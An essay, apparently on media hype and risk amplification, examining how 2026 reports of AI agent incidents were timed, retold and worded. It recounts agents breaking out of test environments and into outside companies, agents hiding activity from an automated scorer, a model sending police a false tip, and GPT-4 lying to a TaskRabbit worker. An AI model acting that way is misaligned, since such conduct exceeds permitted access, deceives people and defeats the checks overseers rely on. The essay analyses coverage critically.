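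A prototype can also lead journalists to ignore corrections. In Vasterman's collection, Gonçalo Pereira Rosa describes how the Portuguese news media turned a small incident on a Lisbon beach into a mass robbery by black attackers. Reporters immediately compared it to the *arrastões*, the mass muggings on Brazilian beaches, and ignored information that contradicted the comparison until the wave of coverage had ended.

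### When is a wave a hype?

Vasterman called these episodes "media hype", which his 2004 dissertation defined as a news wave that one event triggers and that self-reinforcing processes within news production enlarge. He later saw a problem with the term, because it implies exaggeration, and for many subjects nobody can say how much coverage would be right. Seismographs measure earthquakes independently of the news, but official counts of child abuse or "random violence" rise with the coverage, because the definition changes during the wave and both victims and authorities become more willing to report cases. Vasterman now prefers to treat hype as a way of working that newsrooms switch to under certain conditions, whether or not the danger is real.

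Counts of AI incidents are more like counts of child abuse than counts of earthquakes, because specialists disagree about what qualifies as an incident and the people who might report one have more reason to do so after a scandal.

Annie Waldherr built a computer model of a media arena and found that journalists adapting to each other's reporting were enough to produce waves. Outside sources weren't necessary, though they made the waves longer, more frequent and more volatile. A simulation can only show that such a mechanism would work, but Anne Hardy found evidence of imitation in real newsrooms. She interviewed Belgian reporters straight after the March 2016 terrorist attacks in Brussels and found that they imitated other news desks more when they were unsure what to do. Few reporters can judge for themselves what an AI agent's transcript means, so there is probably a good deal of imitation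 in coverage of AI.

The evidence that social media or the speed of online news causes these waves is weak. Wouter van Atteveldt and his colleagues searched about four million articles published in the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* from 1950 to 2014 and found no increase in news waves. Their study covers only one newspaper and ends before today's news technology, but the reporters Fishman studied created a wave before social media or online news existed.

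### Two stories or ten

If each reported incident gets one story, the number of stories in a month equals the number of incidents times the share that journalists report. Suppose that AI systems cause 50 incidents a month and newspapers report 4 per cent of them, so readers see two stories. If a key event then makes editors interested and they report 20 per cent, readers see ten stories from the same number of incidents.

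| | Incidents in the month | Share reported | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the key event | 50 | 4% | 2 |
| Journalists report more | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| More incidents happen | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| Some of each | 100 | 10% | 10 |

A newspaper reader couldn't tell the last three rows apart. The table leaves out a fourth way to get from two stories to ten, in which somebody searches old records and finds eight incidents from earlier months. This can happen without any change in the number of new incidents or the share of them that newspapers report. The figures here are invented, but the dates of the 2026 incidents suggest that this fourth way matters a great deal.

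### The incidents in the order they happened

The table below covers six incidents or groups of incidents for which both the month of the event and the date of the announcement are public.

| Incident | Happened | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September | About 4 months |
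| Agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | May and June | 28 September | 3 to 5 months |
| An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare statistics portal | June | 24 September | About 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July; OpenAI named as the source on 21 July | 3 days; 8 days |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | 9 October | 2 to 3 months |

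The Hugging Face attack was the first of the six incidents to be reported, though it was among the last to happen. All six were over by the end of July, but four became public between 18 September and 9 October, so to a reader in early October, trouble seemed to be spreading from company to company after Hugging Face.

The table shows that the incidents announced close together in late September happened at different times. It can't show that agents behaved better in August and September. If an incident typically takes three or four months to become public, one from September would surface around the new year, so any list ordered by event date will seem to tail off towards the present.

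Anthropic's case shows how quickly one disclosure can lead to others. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, because it had found suspicious transcripts. It identified all three incidents the next day, told the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic urged other laboratories to run similar reviews, and within a week Meta disclosed a case from the same contractor's tests. Journalists and outside researchers were also looking for incidents. Google made its announcement after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, and researchers at Transluce found the Canadian attempts.

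In Fishman's New York, the police already had the reports, and newsrooms decided which to use. In 2026, however, the companies didn't know about some of their own incidents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, neither it nor its testing partner knew about the open internet connection until extra monitoring revealed it. Editors therefore could not have reported the April incident in April. The attack on Hugging Face first made people look harder for incidents, which then gave newsrooms more to select from.

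Anthropic's review is also useful because it includes the number of cases in which nothing went wrong. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access, or about one run in 23,500. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 10 September the company had widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in all, every one in tests built by the same partner. The second search covered more than 3,000 times as many records and added one incident. The two searches covered different kinds of records, so comparing them doesn't show how the rate changed, and a search finds only what its designers think to look for. Still, the results suggest that break-ins of this type were concentrated in one faulty test environment rather than spread undetected across the company's records.

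Headlines on 31 July show that a key event can affect how journalists describe later events, as well as which ones they choose to cover. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models also hacked three organizations on their own*, used the word "also" to present Anthropic's announcement as a sequel to OpenAI's. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, described both incidents as escapes in effect. OpenAI's agents did escape, by exploiting an unknown flaw in the software around them. Claude's testers had left a connection open by mistake and told it that there was none. Anthropic, which had an interest in that account, said that no model had tried to get out. Claude did breach three companies, but "escaped" made a badly configured test sound like a repeat of the Hugging Face attack. That attack seems to have served as the kind of model for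 later coverage that Brosius and Eps described, although they studied which events journalists choose and not how they word headlines.

### Counts that come from the news

The two best-known databases of AI incidents can't show whether incidents have really become more frequent, because their editors and software find incidents mainly through the news. When journalists report a larger share of incidents, the databases record more of them, even if no more have occurred.

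*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes a collection of more than 750 incidents based on over 3,000 third-party reports. The database's editors acknowledge that they often have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. In the Netherlands, for example, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when that began or ended, and an editor could record it as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Anthropic's announcement raises the same problem on a small scale, since four of the six test runs hit the same company and Anthropic counted them as one incident.

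Paeth and colleagues also note that journalists may merge incidents into a larger narrative and leave out the details needed to record each one separately. Merging incidents this way can therefore lower the number of incidents counted as well as raise it.

The databases can show how the subjects of coverage have changed. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) used statistical software to sort the database's reports by topic. In 2015 and 2016 there were few reports, mostly about robots, self-driving cars, and racism and sexism in search algorithms. Coverage of robots faded after 2018, but coverage of self-driving cars did not. By 2019 attention had moved towards systems that affect many people at once, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI shot up. The three were students, and nobody had peer-reviewed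 their analysis. They note that reports fell in 2022 because the database took in fewer of them, not because there were fewer incidents, so it is easy to read too much into such figures.

The OECD's monitor collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards as they appear, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts them into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking one, and others came and went. A theme's share doesn't show how many events occurred, and it can fall even while stories about the theme increase. If total coverage doubles and stories about privacy grow by half, privacy's share falls by a quarter.

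Newsrooms also differ in which AI harms they tend to cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify and classify the harms in 31,252 English-language articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks got the most attention overall, but substantially less in Israel and India. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks. An AI agent that breaks into a company without a malicious person behind it fits neither preference well, which may have made the story easier for both sides to take up in 2026, though nobody has yet tested this.

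*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, covered 27 countries over the same period. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-related and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. Both studies' samples leave out paywalled articles and everything not in English, so they may miss much of what influential newspapers printed. Their results agree with the other evidence that catastrophe was a minor theme in AI news before 2026. The press therefore had plenty of other AI harms from which it could have made a different wave in the summer of 2026. This research is partly circular, because some of the search terms used to find articles about AI came from press reports in the AI Incident Database.

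### The case for a real increase

A critic could reply that AI incidents have good reason to rise now, while crime in New York had no particular reason to rise in 1976. Companies run far more agents than they did a year or two ago and give them more access. With the same fault and failure rate, a company that ran ten times as many tests as Anthropic reviewed would get about 60 bad runs, compared with Anthropic's six. Criminologists accept that some crime waves are real. Best notes that they often explain these waves by a growing share of young men, who commit the most crime, in the population. A growing population of agents would likewise produce a real rise in AI incidents.

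The number of agents in use is a good reason to expect more incidents overall, but whether greater capability raises or lowers the rate per run is an open question. More capable agents can cause serious incidents that weaker ones couldn't, such as breaking into a system by finding a weak password. But greater capability can also help an agent recognize that it has strayed from its task. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it concluded that its target was real and unrelated to the exercise, while another continued after concluding that its target was probably real.

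So a real increase is likely, but the announcements of that September are poor evidence for it because many of them concerned events from the spring and early summer. Better evidence would start with a list of incidents by the date they happened and the number of runs in each month. If incidents rise only as fast as runs, agents have become more common but no more prone to misbehave. A rise in incidents per run would mean that something about the agents or the tasks has changed.

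Investigators would also have to search every month's records in the same way. A company that installs better monitoring in July will find more incidents in August even if nothing else changes, unless it applies the new monitoring to the old records too. Somebody other than the developers should do some of the counting. The owners of the systems that agents enter could supply their own logs, but these would also need a proper search, because two of the organisations in Anthropic's review had noticed nothing.

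A rougher test, which doesn't require access to any company's records, is how serious the incidents are. Serious harm is hard to overlook, so a deliberate search should mostly turn up minor or forgotten events, while a real increase should bring more serious ones as well. The disclosures from mid-September to early October included failed attempts and a spam tip, which makes them look more like the product of searching. A breakdown of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts by month would be more informative. If the search went back well before April 2026 and found nothing from that period despite many comparable tests, that would be real evidence that the problem was new.

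## How do retelling and word choice make different events look alike?

The incidents described in the original disclosures of September 2026 differed a great deal, but few people read those disclosures. Most people hear of an incident from a headline, a podcast or a colleague, and each person who retells it leaves out some details and rewords the rest.

### Passing a risk along a chain

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) measured what information is lost as people pass it along a chain of conversations. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent that the participants knew practically nothing about. That person then discussed it freely with a second person, who talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers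 ran 15 chains, transcribed the conversations and tracked 61 separate pieces of information.

Most of the information was lost by the end. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, and two of those survived. Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. On the fitted curves, about a quarter of the alarming statements remained at the tenth position, but only a ninth of the reassuring ones. Alarming statements therefore made up a growing share of the conversation, even as their number fell.

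Speakers tended to bend the message towards their own view of the risk, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved a little less than half the distance from their earlier view towards the message they heard:

new view = old view + 0.45 × (message − old view)

If someone rates a danger at 40 out of 100 and then hears a message in which 80 per cent of the judgements are negative, their rating would rise to 58. They would then pass on a more worried version than they would have before hearing it.

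In the experiment, retelling made the chains less alike in detail, but a larger share of what they carried as a group became alarming. The first speakers in any two chains had about half their information in common, while the tenth speakers had only about an eighth. One chain ended up on breastfeeding and another on Greenpeace protests. Accounts of two AI incidents could grow alike in the same way. Retelling could strip out the details that distinguish a badly configured test from a false police tip, until all that remains of either is that an AI did something dangerous.

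Retelling does not always make people more afraid. The participants were already fairly worried about chemicals. In computer simulations based on the experiment, Moussaïd and colleagues found that a group of like-minded people eventually changes almost any message to fit its existing view, whether that view is alarming or reassuring. Engineers who trust their safeguards would presumably retell the incidents of summer 2026 as a series of configuration errors.

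How negative a message becomes in retelling also seems to depend on its subject. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) compared nuclear energy with food additives in 14 chains totalling 154 people, who passed on written messages instead of talking. The first person in each chain read four documents with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Across the chains, 74 per cent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, against 65 per cent for additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the additive chains. Psychologists call nuclear accidents a dread risk, meaning one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. An AI takeover would fit that description at least as well.

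Each chain split in two at the sixth position, and in one branch the sixth person read the original documents as well as the latest message. These people distorted 20 per cent of statements, compared with 61 per cent in the other branch. Yet in the nuclear chains their messages were not significantly less negative. If that holds outside the laboratory, a newspaper could correct every fact in a story and leave its readers just as worried. But the evidence is thin, because seven nuclear chains are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The difference between the two subjects also did not grow significantly along the chain, so the claim that dread speeds up the drift has less support than the claim that nuclear messages were more negative overall.

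Neither experiment involved AI. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* reports one that did, on using generative AI for health advice. Messages that played up the risks made participants see more risk, and had a larger effect than either the type of model or how far it exceeded expectations. However, the experiment tested a single message, with no retelling. A frightened public also does not necessarily exaggerate more. A follow-up to the triclosan study, *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, found that stress reduced amplification.

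### Three anecdotes and their records

People were retelling stories about disobedient AI long before the Hugging Face attack, and the original records for three of the best-known stories are public.

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published a paper about chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. Two bots trained against each other drifted from English into repetitive strings of words, because nothing in their scoring rewarded proper English. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they kept one of the pair fixed during training. By the end of July, newspapers were reporting that the bots had invented their own language and that Facebook had shut them down. The technology site BGR wrote that the engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected that changing the settings of an experiment isn't the same as shutting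 down an AI.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbade a strike, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary, and Vice reported that a drone "goes rogue". Hamilton then said he had misspoken, and that the simulation was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run. The journalists had repeated his story fairly accurately, and the error was in the original. Chain experiments start from carefully chosen texts, so they don't allow for this kind of error.

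Two months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4 with a report on its safety tests. In one test, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The evaluators, from the group that later became METR, had given GPT-4 a good deal of help. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website, because GPT-4 couldn't use a browser. The popular version omits this help, and in it GPT-4 decided to hire a human and tricked him. According to the same report, the model was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help. Still, the model came up with the false excuse itself, and newspapers had good reason to report it.

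All three popular versions have the same plot, in which a machine acts on its own against the people in charge of it or without their knowledge. According to the records, one was a flaw in a scoring rule, one never happened, and one was a test in which a person did much of the work. Each retelling left out different facts, but the resulting stories are hard to tell apart.

Professional reporters can make this kind of mistake within hours. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, Ball (2026) describes how several large news organisations reported in January that Elon Musk's company xAI was fixing its chatbot, Grok, which had produced sexualised images of girls. xAI had not said this, and its press office had answered Reuters with the stock phrase "legacy media lies". Reuters took its "statement" from a post that Grok had generated after a user asked for a "heartfelt apology".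 Other newsrooms adapted the Reuters story, which Reuters later amended. Unlike the participants in the experiments, reporters at those newsrooms could have checked the original post, but they relied on an agency they normally had reason to trust.

### One figure, four versions

The best-known number from 2026 comes from METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack, which gave two figures, one for the agents that exchanged messages and one for those that joined in. The news agency AFP, Futrelle in *The Nation* and a column in the Indian business newspaper Mint each reported only one of them.

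| Account | Number of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| METR, August | About 1,200, of which about 700 | The 1,200 exchanged messages and files; the 700 joined the attack |
| AFP, August | Nearly 700 | Coordinated the attack |
| Futrelle, September | Some 1,200 | Coordinated the attack, planned it and attempted a cover-up |
| Mint, September, quoting another story | 700 | Escaped their test environment and hacked the servers |

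AFP's headline and the sentence in Mint give the number of attackers accurately, while Futrelle's figure is about 70 per cent too high. Compared with the triclosan chains, these retellings preserved the number well, probably because METR's report was online and any writer could look it up. They were less accurate about the roughly 500 agents that exchanged messages without joining the attack. AFP and Mint leave these agents out, and Futrelle counts them among the attackers. They matter for judging the danger, which depends partly on whether they declined to take part, were busy with something else or never had the chance.

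"Seven hundred agents" also sounds like 700 separate machines. The agents were many runs of a few models, so a fault in one model could show up in hundreds of agents at once. "Cover-up" suggests that the agents were hiding from people, when they were hiding from an automated scorer.

Writers used the same number to support different arguments. Futrelle argued that the public should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively. The columnist in Mint argued that frightening stories help AI companies impress investors.

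### One name for unlike systems

Even accurate retellings usually call their subject "AI". In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, which treats the current alarm as a moral panic, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that the term has no single referent, a property they call referential indeterminacy. A speaker may use it for a computational technique, a particular model, an application, the data centres behind it or a superintelligence that nobody has built, and may switch between these meanings without noticing.

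They distinguish it from two related problems. "AI" is conceptually indeterminate because nobody has found generally accepted conditions that a system must meet to count as AI. It may also be ontologically indeterminate, which would mean that the systems called AI have no common nature and are grouped together mainly because of history, institutions and marketing. A term can have one of these problems without the others. For example, biologists could agree on exactly which plants to call weeds even though weeds have no common biological nature.

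Referential indeterminacy best explains, of the three, how separate incidents come to seem connected. "AI denied her a loan" and "AI hacked a company" have the same grammatical subject, so the second sounds like another act by whatever denied the loan, although the two systems may have little else in common. Luccioni and LaCroix add that words such as "autonomous" and "agentic" (acting as an agent) strengthen this effect by making software, hardware, security rules and human labour seem like a single actor.

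A term can be useful even when it covers very different things, however. "Vehicle" includes both bicycles and tankers, yet road safety is still a coherent subject. The break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also had much in common technically, since all of them involved agents built on large language models and most happened during security tests. The argument against grouping different events together applies much more strongly to lists that combine those agents with surveillance cameras, court software or a bank's outage.

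### What changed in the language of the news

The word was already taking on new meanings before 2026. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They used software to assign semantic frames to the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. In linguistics, a semantic frame is a type of situation with roles to fill, a narrower idea than Entman's frame. For example, the "Warning" frame has a speaker, an addressee and a topic, and it usually appears when a writer uses the verb "warn".

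| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| "Warning", per 10,000 frames | 8 | 23 |
| "Catastrophe", per 10,000 frames | 13 | 12 |
| Danger-related sentences that present AI as the source of danger (two coders) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Danger-related sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI (two coders) | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |
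| Sentences in which AI thinks or speaks | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Warnings tripled as a share of the frames. Because the software also found far more frames after the launch, the number of warnings rose from 37 to 845. Words for catastrophe did not become more common, and about 1.9 per cent of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, both before and after the launch. The increase in warnings may reflect the events being covered rather than alarmism by journalists. The second half of the period included the open letter of March 2023 and Hinton's departure from Google, and a reporter can hardly cover a warning without using the word.

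The growth in mentions of vague threats is probably more important in making incidents look alike. Readers can tell deepfake fraud apart from other kinds of events, but writers can apply a phrase like "the risks of AI" to any event. Ryazanov and colleagues call "AI" a floating signifier, a word whose meaning shifts as people attach new things to it.

The fall in the last row of the table is surprising, given how often critics complain about humanlike language. It is partly due to timing, because in the summer of 2022 many sites ran articles on what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age, and these made up more than a fifth of the humanlike sentences from before the launch. The number of humanlike sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011, so an ordinary newspaper reader saw them more often. But a later study of a news collection of more than 20 billion words also found that writers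 rarely combine "AI" or "ChatGPT" with verbs such as "knows" and "means", according to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026).

Both counts covered only descriptions of machines thinking or speaking, so they would miss the vocabulary of 2026. "The agents escaped," for example, contains no verb of thinking, but it implies that the agents wanted to get out.

### "Rogue" and "escape"

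Describing software as "rogue" or saying it "escaped" implies that it had a motive, and the same motive in every incident. "Rogue" suggests someone who has turned against a group they once belonged to, like an elephant that has left its herd or a trader who has deceived the bank. "Escape" suggests a captive who would rather be elsewhere.

"Escape" describes how OpenAI's agents got out, though not why. It fits Anthropic's break-ins poorly, and it doesn't fit the model that sent Philadelphia's police a false tip, because that model hadn't been confined. A headline that calls all of these "rogue AI" omits most of what an engineer would need to know to prevent another incident.

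Some newsrooms had begun to worry about this. In May 2026, the new edition of the *Associated Press Stylebook*, a guide that many American journalists follow, added an entry on "AI agent". *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the entry described agents as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution and advised writers to explain the specific use. In late September, the Stylebook's editors reminded journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". They recommended explaining what a system does and how well, who built it and whom it could affect. Two months earlier, ABC News had run an Associated Press story under a headline about "rogue AI models" that "broke free from human control".

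Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, an advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli, applied the guidance to the summer's incidents. She described how a child in her family got an iPad onto a hotel's Wi-Fi, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. The comparison effectively makes the incidents sound less dramatic, but it still involves goals, because she attributes the child's success to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation".

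The linguist Emily M. Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie take a stricter view. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026), they object even to saying that a system makes mistakes. They argue that humanlike wording oversells systems and hides their limits. Their follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026), recommends describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and making people the ones who act. "Claude hacked three companies" might become "Anthropic and a contractor ran software that broke into three companies". The new version is clumsier, as they admit such rephrasings can be, but it sounds much less like a scene from *Terminator*. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, an opinion piece in the trade magazine *Editor and Publisher*, Davis argues more specifically that attributing intentions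 to AI can exaggerate the threat.

There is limited evidence that such wording changes what readers believe. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Inie, Bender and others in which humanlike descriptions of a system did not necessarily make members of the public trust it more. That study was about trust, and the effect on fear could be different.

### Whether "malfunction" is any better

*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) treats the angry response to the Stylebook's reminder as comic, but some of the objections were serious. The Russian technology site iXBT reported that Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic thought a style guide should not draw such confident metaphysical conclusions. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people can use words for mental states without claiming that anyone is conscious, as an Associated Press film critic did when describing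 Optimus Prime, the robot hero of *Transformers*. Dean Ball of OpenAI went furthest, saying current systems clearly think and understand. All three work for companies that benefit when their products seem intelligent, but Shevlin's point doesn't depend on who makes it, and a journalist can accept it without accepting Ball's claim.

Describing a machine by its goals also helps people predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued decades ago that the best way to predict a chess computer's next move is to ask which move would help it win. Someone who refuses to mention winning because the machine wants nothing has to trace its program instead, and will usually lose. The same applies to an agent that plans over many steps. A reader told only of a "malfunction" would expect a broken machine, which tends to stop or repeat itself. But when its first attempts failed in the British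 test, Mythos 5 changed its method and kept the same objective.

Two humanlike descriptions of an AI agent can differ in how well the evidence supports them. "The agent was trying to complete the test" and "the agent wanted to be free" both attribute a goal, but the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack support only the first. Bender and Inie could object that the first description will still lead readers to the second, since "trying" is also a word for people. They may be right, but the first description at least names a specific goal, which further evidence could show to be wrong.

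The descriptions also lead to different expectations about what would happen if OpenAI repaired the flaw through which its agents got out. If the agents malfunctioned, the repair should end the problem. If they wanted to be free, they should look for another exit whatever their task. If they were trying to complete a test, they should look for another exit only when something outside would help them complete it. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, which is hard to reconcile with a general wish to break out, though a single case can't settle the matter. Engineers could check more directly by giving agents an exercise they can finish entirely inside a closed environment and counting how many still try to leave.

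## Why do people accept the story from one another, and how many now believe it?

Almost no one who heard about the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' transcripts. Most people judged the danger by the examples they could remember and by how worried everyone else seemed. Those are usually sensible guides, but they can lead a whole population to a belief that little evidence supports. In polls from September and October 2026, about a third of Americans took the risk of extinction very seriously. Many had already thought extinction likely before July.

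### What comes to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named it in 1973. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. More than two-thirds of them chose the first position for most of the letters. All of the letters tested are more common in third place, but words that begin with them are easier to think of.

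People often judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples. This usually works, because common things leave more examples to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable. People who see every plane crash on the news, and none of the safe landings, tend to overestimate the danger of flying. Newspaper readers in the summer of 2026 were in a similar position. They read about the six test runs in which Claude broke into real companies, but probably few had a clear picture of the other 141,000 runs.

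Nobody can remember an example of human extinction, but people can imagine one, and imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the American election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* already has a complete extinction scenario in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). "People relate to that," he said, although his own main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

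### Learning from what others say

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended this account to how people influence one another. In an availability cascade, a belief spreads in a self-reinforcing loop. Public talk about a danger makes examples easier to recall, which makes the danger seem more likely, which leads more people to talk about it. The cascade grows because people infer facts from what others say and because they say what earns approval.

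A small example shows how inference alone can mislead careful people. Suppose a technology is either dangerous or safe, with even odds. Several people examine it in turn. Each forms a private judgement, which has a two-in-three chance of being right, and then announces a verdict. Later speakers hear the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own private judgement.

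Say the technology is in fact safe. The chance that the first two speakers both get it wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. If that happens, the third speaker hears "dangerous" twice. Her own judgement may be "safe", but each judgement is worth odds of 2 to 1, so she calculates:

odds that it is dangerous = 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1

The third speaker therefore also says "dangerous", and she is reasoning correctly. The fourth speaker realises that she would have said so whatever she privately thought, so he learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position she was. So is everyone after him, which means a thousand people could end up agreeing because of two mistakes.

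The first two speakers are both right four times in nine and both wrong one time in nine, and in either case everyone after them repeats their answer. In the remaining four cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. In the long run, one group in five settles on the wrong answer, which is better than one person judging alone, who is wrong one time in three. But if 101 people voted without hearing each other, the majority would be right more than 99 times in 100. The group does worse than this when its members hear each other because most of them repeat the earlier answer and their own judgments go unused.

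The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reproduced this in a laboratory in 1997. They used two urns with different majority colours, each making up two-thirds of the balls in its urn. Participants privately drew a ball from one of the urns and took turns guessing which urn it was, earning money for correct guesses. A cascade formed in most rounds where one was possible.

Public debate about AI differs from the example because people also give their reasons. Anyone can read METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one report that outsiders can check is better evidence than a long series of verdicts without reasons. A little new public evidence can also reverse a cascade that rests on two early judgements. Still, readers can easily count the same evidence several times. AFP, Futrelle and the columnist in Mint all relied on METR for the number of agents, so someone who read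 all three had only one source for it. The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei weren't fully independent either, because the three had worked at the same company and had presumably seen much of the same evidence. But their views deserve some weight because they had seen systems that the public hadn't.

About half of the Americans who answered a Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent saw the warnings as marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Later that month, 74 per cent of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some people must have believed a warning from someone they didn't trust.

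### Saying what earns approval

People also adjust what they say to win the approval of those around them. Someone who finds talk of extinction silly may keep quiet in a frightened church group, as may a frightened person among the sceptical technology executives whom the *Wall Street Journal* described. Listeners in both groups then hear only one side and may assume that everyone agrees with it.

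Open talk can therefore spread suddenly even if private opinion hardly changes. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how. In an office of ten people who all privately worry about AI, one person might speak up whatever the others do. Another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for all the others. All ten end up speaking. But if the person who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, only the first person speaks, and a visitor would think that person eccentric. The fears are the same in both cases, and only one person's caution differs slightly.

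Something like this may explain why the break-in at Hugging Face caused less general alarm than Coxon's resignation seven weeks later. After the resignation, people who were already uneasy could repeat what an insider had said openly. But this is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured in July how many people were keeping such worries to themselves.

### Love Canal

One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company buried about 21,000 tons of waste there in the 1940s and early 1950s, covered it and sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. The board built a school on the site, and families moved into new houses nearby.

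In the late 1970s chemicals began to seep into basements. Local reporters wrote about the leaks and residents' illnesses, and Lois Gibbs, whose son attended the school, organised her neighbours. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978, and the state moved out the families closest to the dump. In May 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency released a small pilot study that reported chromosome damage among residents. The study lacked a proper control group, but angry residents held two of the agency's officials hostage for several hours, and within days President Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed hundreds more families to leave. That December, Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up toxic sites across the country.

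Kuran and Sunstein argue that each report of illness made the next one easier to believe, and that politicians had little to gain by asking how good the evidence was. Later research didn't confirm the reported chromosome damage. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that public alarm pushed the government into spending heavily on a grossly exaggerated risk.

Their critics point out that the waste and the leak were real, and that a study of a few hundred families can easily miss an increase in a rare disease. New York's health department studied the former residents decades later. It found no overall excess of cancer, but children born to women from Love Canal had birth defects more often than other children in the county.

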